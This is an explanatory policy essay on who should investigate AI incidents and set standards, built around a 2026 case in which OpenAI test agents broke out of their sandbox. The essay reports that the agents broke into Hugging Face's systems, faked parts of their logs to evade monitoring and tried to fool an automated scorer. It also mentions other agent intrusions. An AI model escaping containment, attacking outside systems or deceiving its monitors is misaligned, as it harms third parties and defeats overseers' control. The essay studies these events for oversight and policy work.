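# Who should investigate AI incidents and set the standards that follow? Accident boards, industry consortia and government security advisories compared

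## What has to happen after an AI system goes wrong?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Afterwards, somebody has to work out why it happened, warn others who might be exposed, and change how people build and run such systems. Aviation, the web and computer security have had institutions for this kind of work for decades, which differ widely in who runs them and what powers they hold. In the AI incidents of 2026, the companies involved did much of the work themselves, sometimes with outsiders they chose.

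The best-known of those incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had also confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, to look for material that would help them do well on the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype, and the rest came from a model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

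According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the main events began on 8 July, and OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent had run from end to end, and admitted that the company did not know whose model was behind it. Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to law enforcement, on a date the notice does not give. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public.

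Press accounts of the delay differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts it at a week, which fits the gap between the end of the break-in and 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the break-in. How the delay ended matters more than its length, because it showed that the two companies had been investigating the same event without knowing it. The alert of 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While following up the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials that the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry.

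OpenAI had also seen earlier signs. On 8 May an agent that could not complete its task offline tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of this happen. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests that the agents were later working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July a shared software service went down, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed off that route and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the escape began. It has since conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

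Outsiders continued to report findings after OpenAI published its report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence of earlier probing by OpenAI's agents. On 13 May, the evidence suggested, the agents had used two users' accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test them for weak points. OpenAI said its report had covered the events of that day, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack, and the researchers saw no sign that it had led to a breach. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees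 learned of their agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had uncovered it.

### Four jobs

The July incident required four separate tasks: collecting reports, investigating causes, warning others and setting standards.

Collecting reports means having a place where anyone who notices a problem can report it, in a form that allows comparison with other reports. In mid-July the information was scattered. OpenAI had records of the takeover of its software service, while Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police and on a public web page. It is hard to say whether a common collector would have connected the two events before 20 July, since OpenAI would have had to report an event that had so far harmed nobody outside the company. But anyone with both files could have matched the details that finally confirmed the connection, a server name and some stolen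 credentials.

A collector will usually also want near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. The failed attempt of 8 May is one of the clearest examples in this case. The events of 26 May already count as an incident under the definition used here, because agents that reach the internet against their operator's settings have exceeded their limits, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. Other collectors define incidents differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards. Its entry on the break-in, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), bases its classification on direct harm to property and to an organisation's assets. A collector that looks for such harm could easily miss much of what OpenAI saw in May, which in hindsight was the most useful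 information anyone had.

Investigating causes takes longer, and people who agree on every date can still disagree about the cause. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, saw a plain failure of containment, because a model that could do these things was not fully inside a sandbox. OpenAI also blamed the agents' behaviour, citing a combination of impossible test tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew others away from their assigned goal. Both accounts may well be right, but they lead to different repairs. A developer who accepts only the first will build a stronger sandbox and leave the training alone. The explanation of the agents' motive also changed as the investigation went on. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. According to Forlini, the research groups METR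 and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

A few days after OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what an inquiry should find out. To judge how alarming the event was, they ask how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the prompts or incentives pushed the models towards cheating. They also ask how the company detected the breach, how fast it told those affected, whether it had seen anything similar before, and on what terms testing will restart. OpenAI's August report answers the question about earlier events in some detail but, as Forlini points out, omits the prompt that the researchers gave the agents.

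Warnings have to go out before all this is finished. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for odd activity, and the advice was sound even though the company did not know who the attacker was. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had privately told JFrog, the maker of the software service that the agents had taken over, about the flaw they had used. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before the public hears. OpenAI therefore had an obvious company to tell and a settled procedure to follow. There was no obvious recipient or settled procedure for a warning that agents under test were seizing control of the systems around them, and Hugging Face encountered those agents five days after OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw, without knowing whose they were.

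The remaining job is setting standards, which means turning what investigators learn into requirements or specifications for everyone who builds or runs such systems. The main general lesson for security in OpenAI's report is that developers should layer several independent controls and never rely on just one. OpenAI also committed to tighter network limits, closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. Those commitments cover only OpenAI's own conduct, so other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do not have to change anything.

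### Why one body seldom does all four

American aviation has long experience with accidents, and it divides the work among three agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, and NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others report near misses. There are reasons for this division, though it looks untidy.

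A safety investigation is meant to find causes and prevent a recurrence, and it does not assign blame or liability. An enforcement investigation is meant to establish whether somebody broke a law, and to impose a penalty if so. The two may cover the same facts, but they need different things from the people involved, and a safety investigation needs candour. For example, a safety investigator would want the staff who advised on 27 June that the test could go on to explain what they saw on their screens and why it looked harmless. If the same investigator can also fine their employer, a competent lawyer will tell the staff to say as little as possible.

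Hugging Face reported the breach to the police, but Clément Delangue, its chief executive, said on 21 July that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Malice matters a good deal to a prosecutor but hardly at all to an engineer trying to prevent the next escape, because the agents would have found the same gaps even in a company with the best of intentions. Enforcement is still necessary. In an interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue argued that agents' attacks must stay illegal and that the companies behind the agents must answer for them, or such attacks will multiply.

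The jobs also take different amounts of time. Hugging Face advised its users within days of the break-in, while OpenAI's account of the causes took until late August. Standards usually take even longer, because the people they affect want a say. An office that has to issue warnings the same day will develop habits that suit it badly for a patient inquiry, and vice versa.

The body that wrote a rule is also poorly placed to find out whether that rule helped cause an accident. This problem is worse than usual in AI, because many of the people who know enough to write a good standard for testing agents work for the companies that would have to follow it. Their knowledge is useful for drafting a specification, but their employment creates a conflict of interest when they have to decide whether a particular company's sandbox was good enough.

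When the work is divided, the bodies doing it must share information. Arnold and Llerena complain that some US state laws restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of the models they use internally. If such information stays in a state agency with little authority, they argue, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. If the bodies share information poorly, dividing the work may be worse than leaving it to one overstretched body that at least has access to everything it collects.

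### Five questions to ask of any model

Institutions that do this work can look alike from a distance. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Who appoints and pays its members?
- What starts its work?
- What evidence can it compel?
- What must it publish?
- Whom do its conclusions bind?

OpenAI's inquiry into its own incident is a useful baseline. OpenAI's staff carried it out with outside lawyers and with experts the company had hired to assist those lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The findings may still be accurate, and the published report includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision of 27 June. But readers have to trust OpenAI's choice of what to include.

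The work started because an alert went off and a victim had gone public. The RubyGems case suggests that without an alert, the company learns of its own agents' conduct from outsiders. An institution that must open a case whenever certain events occur depends less on luck, as long as someone reports those events to it.

OpenAI could search its own records and Hugging Face could search its own, more than 17,000 logged events in all, but neither could demand the other's. Both cooperated. A less willing company could have refused, and then only a body with subpoena power, the legal power to demand documents or testimony, could have obtained its records. Legal power is also of limited use to investigators who cannot analyse what they receive. Hugging Face first tried to study its logs with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real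 attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI may have had no duty to publish anything about the event, since Arnold and Llerena read the state reporting laws as arguably not covering it. Delangue wants mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents and of the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked an agent to do and the steps it then took. He argues that outsiders could use the traces to tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or in the AI. There is a real case for withholding some details, because a full trace of a successful attack may teach the next attacker, and Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need assurances about confidential information. No other company had to follow the conclusions of OpenAI's inquiry, and OpenAI itself could stop following them whenever it chose.

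The five questions have different answers under three established models. An independent accident board, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes but cannot order anyone to make them. An industry consortium, such as the World Wide Web Consortium, brings competing companies and other members together to write and publish technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. A government advisory system, such as that of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gathers reports of weaknesses and threats and issues security advisories, which describe a danger and how to respond to it.

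## Who must be told about an AI incident today, and who may investigate it?

The European Union and California already require frontier developers to report some incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Legislators finished all three laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack is a fair test of them. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report in their state.

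### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to report serious incidents. Under Article 55(1)(c), they must do so "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a timetable for its signatories. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but it has held its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in.

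The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, thinks luck had a good deal to do with OpenAI's report to the EU. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that the duty to report depends on whether an event counts as a "serious incident". The Act defines the term by four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The agents damaged nothing physical, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

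The definition fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, the only kind the Act originally covered. They added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and reused the old definition without adapting it. The Commission has since tried to fix this with guidelines that extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The code of practice has similar wording.

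That still leaves some doubt, because a breach "related to" a model could mean only an attack on the model. LawAI points to one of the guidelines' examples, "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) out of a secure environment. The model is the attacker in that example, so the guidelines arguably cover attacks by models too. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

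It is also uncertain whether the Act, which applies to models on the EU market, covers models that a company only tests or uses internally. Most of the activity in July came from a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems. Since the definition includes incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole event within the duty, including the prototype's part. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the incident.

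Other incidents suggest the gap matters in practice. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, in which its agents flooded the software repository with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that the duty covers attacks by models. It also suggests extending the duty to models used only internally when their actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure that the Act can support this.

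Even a prompt and complete report does not have to lead to an investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research group, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. They also do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### California and New York

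California's law, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy, gives that term four meanings:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
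- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

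The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office will produce an annual summary of them in anonymised, combined form.

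At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. For the first three categories, this is understandable because nobody was hurt and nothing on the public record suggests damage near a billion dollars. The attack was otherwise the kind of event the law describes, and the law counts intangible property, which the EU definition seems to leave out.

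It is less clear whether the incident falls into the fourth category. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. To qualify, the deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI doubts that any developer can judge that with confidence. A company that is unsure has little reason to conclude that it must report the incident. It is also unclear whether the prototype was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

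California's legislature chose this narrow scope. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an office that received a report of every stolen password would learn little about AI. But an agent that escapes its sandbox and attacks another company is hardly routine. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration is now reviewing the definition under an executive order that calls for covering loss-of-control incidents.

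LawAI proposes basing reporting on events a developer can observe instead of judgements about risk. A developer would have to report when a model carried out an autonomous cyberattack or circumvented the developer's controls, whether or not this did harm. The proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony and direct a developer to investigate particular questions. The office currently cannot even require a follow-up report.

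New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, as Pozza, Scott and White explain, and their reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs a compliance company.

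New York's shorter deadline would probably not have changed much in the Hugging Face case. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that New York shares California's definition of catastrophic risk and asks for the same four items in a report. An incident that does not have to be reported in California is therefore unlikely to require a report in New York. New York may find it easier to adapt its rules, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking powers as broad, while California's office cannot add new kinds of incident by regulation.

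### Proposals to catch more incidents

According to GovAI, the public learned of 2026's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached, rather than from mandatory reports. Most of Kara's seven recommendations correspond to something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. If both rules had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' attempts to reach the internet in May. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. To help investigators, he wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent to its operator, which Hugging Face badly needed in mid-July. He would also pilot safe harbours,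 legal promises not to use information reported in good faith against the reporter in specified ways. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, somebody would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

Near misses are the hardest part of a reporting duty to write into law. Agents under test may constantly run into blocked network connections, and a duty to report each one would overwhelm the recipient. LawAI suggests that the EU duty should cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, but developers would then have to make much the same judgement that LawAI finds unworkable in California. For California, LawAI instead suggests that developers report a near miss when they themselves believe it matters to public safety, public health or national security. That test is clearer, but it leaves the decision with the company.

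Voluntary reporting may suit such cases better. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes running three reporting channels together. Organisations would have to report incidents defined in regulations. A voluntary channel would take events outside those definitions, and a citizen channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

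They argue that each channel misses things when it operates alone. In American healthcare, reliance on voluntary reports led to missed incidents and data that nobody could compare. When they wrote, citizen reporting was almost the only channel for AI incidents, and they found only two organisations actively collecting incidents that way. They want a central authority to set minimum requirements and a common classification, which other agencies could adapt to their own fields. They also recommend an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

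The events of 2026 support the case for citizen reports in particular. Outsiders uncovered both the agents' role in the RubyGems incident and the earlier probing of Hugging Face. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Judging by how these incidents came to light, those priorities are backwards, or at least make poor use of the best available source.

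### Who can already compel evidence

Under a reporting duty, an authority receives only what the developer chooses to include in its report. The European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees can demand more, and all four have taken an interest in the 2026 incidents.

The European Commission's inquiry covers OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its requests to leading developers, the AI Office asks about external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments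 they cannot break out of. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It could open formal proceedings in December or January.

Its legal footing is uncertain because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act also requires developers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, so it probably covers at least some of how they run those tests, though no court has ruled on this.

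The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer. A spokesperson confirmed that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to an unnamed Axios source, each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (relayed in Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The source also said the agency planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (quoted in Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

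In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He may still have a case despite the finding that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address the risk that a model used internally will evade its developer's oversight. If OpenAI's conduct in June and July fell short of its published framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

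Congress has so far obtained the least information. Its committees can issue subpoenas, but in September members relied on letters. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In another letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and for any restrictions the company had placed on its outside investigators. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for leaving either letter unanswered. Mission Local wrote that month that members had demanded key records "to little avail". Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber.

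### Why companies tell an enforcer less

The Commission, the FTC and Bonta are all looking for breaches of the law, so they can expect guarded answers, as in any enforcement investigation. The FTC, for example, uses its demands to gather evidence for possible litigation, so a company's lawyers will review every answer as something that could be used in court.

The honest admissions that are most useful to safety investigators can also be the most useful to litigators. OpenAI's admission that it missed warning signs gives engineers a reason to change how staff handle alerts, but it is also evidence litigators can use to show that the company could have seen the attack coming. LawAI wants Congress to amend the main federal anti-hacking law to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through their agents. There is a good case for that, but recklessness depends on which warnings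 people noticed and disregarded. Adopting the amendment would therefore give staff more reason to keep quiet about the decisions a safety investigator most needs to understand.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack may already show the effect. Mission Local reports that the researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI may have had other reasons for those limits, but the excluded topics include much of what a regulator or a plaintiff would want to know.

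Present reporting laws do little to ease the problem. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but does not bar the Attorney General from using them against the company that sent them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours for companies that take part in reporting, and penalties for those that misreport negligently or on purpose. Without the penalties, a safe harbour would also protect a company that reported only part of what happened. LawAI suggests a milder version for the EU, in which the AI Office would presume good faith from developers who report all their incidents and focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions.

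It is hard to say how much more candid any of this would make companies. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. This could mean that companies hold back whenever disclosure is voluntary, or that they hold back when the recipient can fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes the choice of recipient among its design questions. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that do not regulate. In American aviation, confidential near-miss reports go to NASA, which cannot revoke a pilot's licence.

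## How does an accident investigation board work?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) voted on the cause just under a year later, and in September 2026 it was still arguing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the remedies. The case used most of the board's powers, and the agency criticized most was another part of the federal government.

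### From the crash to the vote

Section 1131 of Title 49 (Transportation) of the US Code requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the country and establish the probable cause. (The other section numbers below come from the same title.) Federal regulations require the aircraft's operator to notify the board immediately, and watch officers take calls around the clock. After a major crash, the board sends a team of specialists led by an investigator-in-charge, along with one of its five members to speak to the public. For the Washington crash, the investigator-in-charge was Brice Banning and the board member was Todd Inman.

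Board staff then take control of the physical evidence. Section 1134 lets them enter the site, inspect records and test any part of the aircraft, and section 1155 makes it a crime to take or hide pieces of the wreck. Other federal agencies may run their own inquiries at the same time, but the board's inquiry has priority unless the Attorney General decides the crash may have been a deliberate crime, in which case the FBI leads. If somebody refuses to cooperate, section 1113 lets the board issue subpoenas and ask a federal court to enforce them, a power the government's later Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

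Most companies cooperate without a subpoena, partly because the board's party system lets the companies and agencies involved in an accident supply experts to the official investigation. Francis (2026) explained to members of the pilots' union that the board formed 13 groups in the Washington case, on subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance. An NTSB specialist leads each group, and the parties' experts work in it. The parties included the FAA, the Army, the airline and the pilots' union.

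The regulations bar a party from sending lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages, and from releasing information about the investigation without the board's approval. Parties can submit proposed findings at the end, but they have no part in the analysis or in the decision on the cause. The board's main sanction is to remove a party from the investigation, as it did to the carmaker Tesla in April 2018, when Tesla published its own account of a fatal crash in California during the investigation.

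The board gains knowledge it could never afford to keep on staff. The people who know most about how a particular altimeter misreads usually work for whoever makes, uses or maintains it. The parties learn early what went wrong and can start fixing it before the report comes out.

The groups first write down the facts, and the board publishes these in a public docket, a file that also holds interview transcripts, test results and data. Section 1114 makes most of this material public but forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish transcripts. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Banning, 2026), the slide presentation to the board on the Washington crash, follows that rule. It lists animations with air traffic control audio but only a written transcript of the pilots' voices. The docket for the crash opened in the summer of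 2025, around a three-day hearing at which FAA and Army witnesses testified in public.

The board can issue warnings before it finishes an investigation. In March 2025, six weeks after the crash, it issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters off the stretch of route where the collision had happened whenever airliners were using the runway involved. The FAA closed that stretch within days. In its preliminary report, the board also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had held data on these near misses all along.

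On 27 January 2026 the NTSB's members met in public and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the agency's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Some of the findings concern the night of the collision: a controller with a high workload, separate radio frequencies for helicopters and airplanes, and transmissions that blocked one another. But the official probable cause, quoted in part in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with decisions made years earlier. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route and the data, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system had also relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The statement then covers the night itself, when the tower team lost track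 of the situation under a heavy workload and the helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the jet by sight. The NTSB also criticized the Army, which did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports and so never noticed how often they flew above the permitted height.

A year is fast for this kind of work. The 99 major reports that the board approved from 2016 to 2020 took 20.3 months on average, according to a staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022).

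### Staff and money

The board is small for its workload. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asks for $145 million, the same as the year before, and nearly three-quarters of it goes on pay and benefits. The money would fund 445 full-time posts, but departures and a federal hiring freeze had cut the workforce to 412 by June 2025. Its staff respond to more than 1,300 new accidents a year. At the time of the request, they were working on over 1,000 domestic cases and helping with more than 200 foreign ones.

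Few of these cases resemble the Washington investigation. The board has investigated more than 151,000 aviation accidents and incidents since 1967, and most end in a short brief about a small aircraft. Outside aviation, it has more freedom to choose its cases. It investigates only selected highway crashes, for example, which is how a few hundred people can also cover railways, ships, pipelines and commercial spaceflight.

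### Why it can recommend but not order

When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, it placed the board inside the new Department of Transportation for administrative purposes, but it moved the board out in 1974. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explain that the department has wide responsibilities for running and regulating transport, and an accident may expose a failure in how it carries them out. The FAA, for example, is part of the department. After the Washington collision, an investigator who reported to the Secretary of Transportation would have had to tell the Secretary that the department's own route design had helped to cause 67 deaths.

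For the same reason, the board cannot make rules, since it might later have to investigate them. It cannot fine anyone for breaking them either, because it needs people to be candid. Leaving rulemaking to the FAA also lets the NTSB recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next crash, whereas the FAA normally has to weigh a new rule's cost and take public comments before imposing it. It is useful to have somebody in government who can do this, though some of the board's recommendations will go further than the regulator thinks reasonable.

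The board sends its recommendations by letter. On 17 February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. The other nine went to the Department of Transportation, a military aviation policy board and RTCA, a private body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment. In one of the specific requests, the board asks the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter between aircraft and a public database of such encounters, to prevent them from being overlooked again, as 15,000 were before.

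In each letter, the board says it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". When the recommendation is to the FAA, Section 1135 requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within that time, state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for a refusal. The Army received the same request but does not have this legal duty.

The board then grades the answers, for years if necessary. A recommendation stays open until the recipient does what the board asked or something the board considers as good, or until the board gives up and closes it as unacceptable. The FAA's quick closure of the helicopter route in March 2025 is the sort of action that lets the board close a recommendation with a good grade. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September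 the board judged 11 of the FAA's replies to the 33 later recommendations unacceptable. The board gives a reply that grade when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

The board's most contested recommendation is that the FAA require much of the fleet to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the position of other aircraft. The board calculated that it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By September the agency had not said whether it intended to write a rule.

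Congress has tried to provide the direction. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a broader bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The NTSB had helped with the drafting, and said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the House text would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. In mid-September the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Congress to pass legislation.

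Eleven of the 33 answers were unacceptable and 22 were not, although an acceptable answer may only be a promise. The FAA also says it has completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities and is reviewing routes in six. The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations in its history and has long estimated that recipients adopt around four in five. That figure relies on the board's own grading, and it counts a request to revise a training manual the same as a request to refit thousands of aircraft. The Washington case suggests that the board is good at getting attention and cheap changes, but much less effective when a remedy is expensive and the regulator is reluctant. Even then, the regulator's reluctance is on the public record, with reasons and a date, and members of Congress can use it.

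### What its reports cannot do in court

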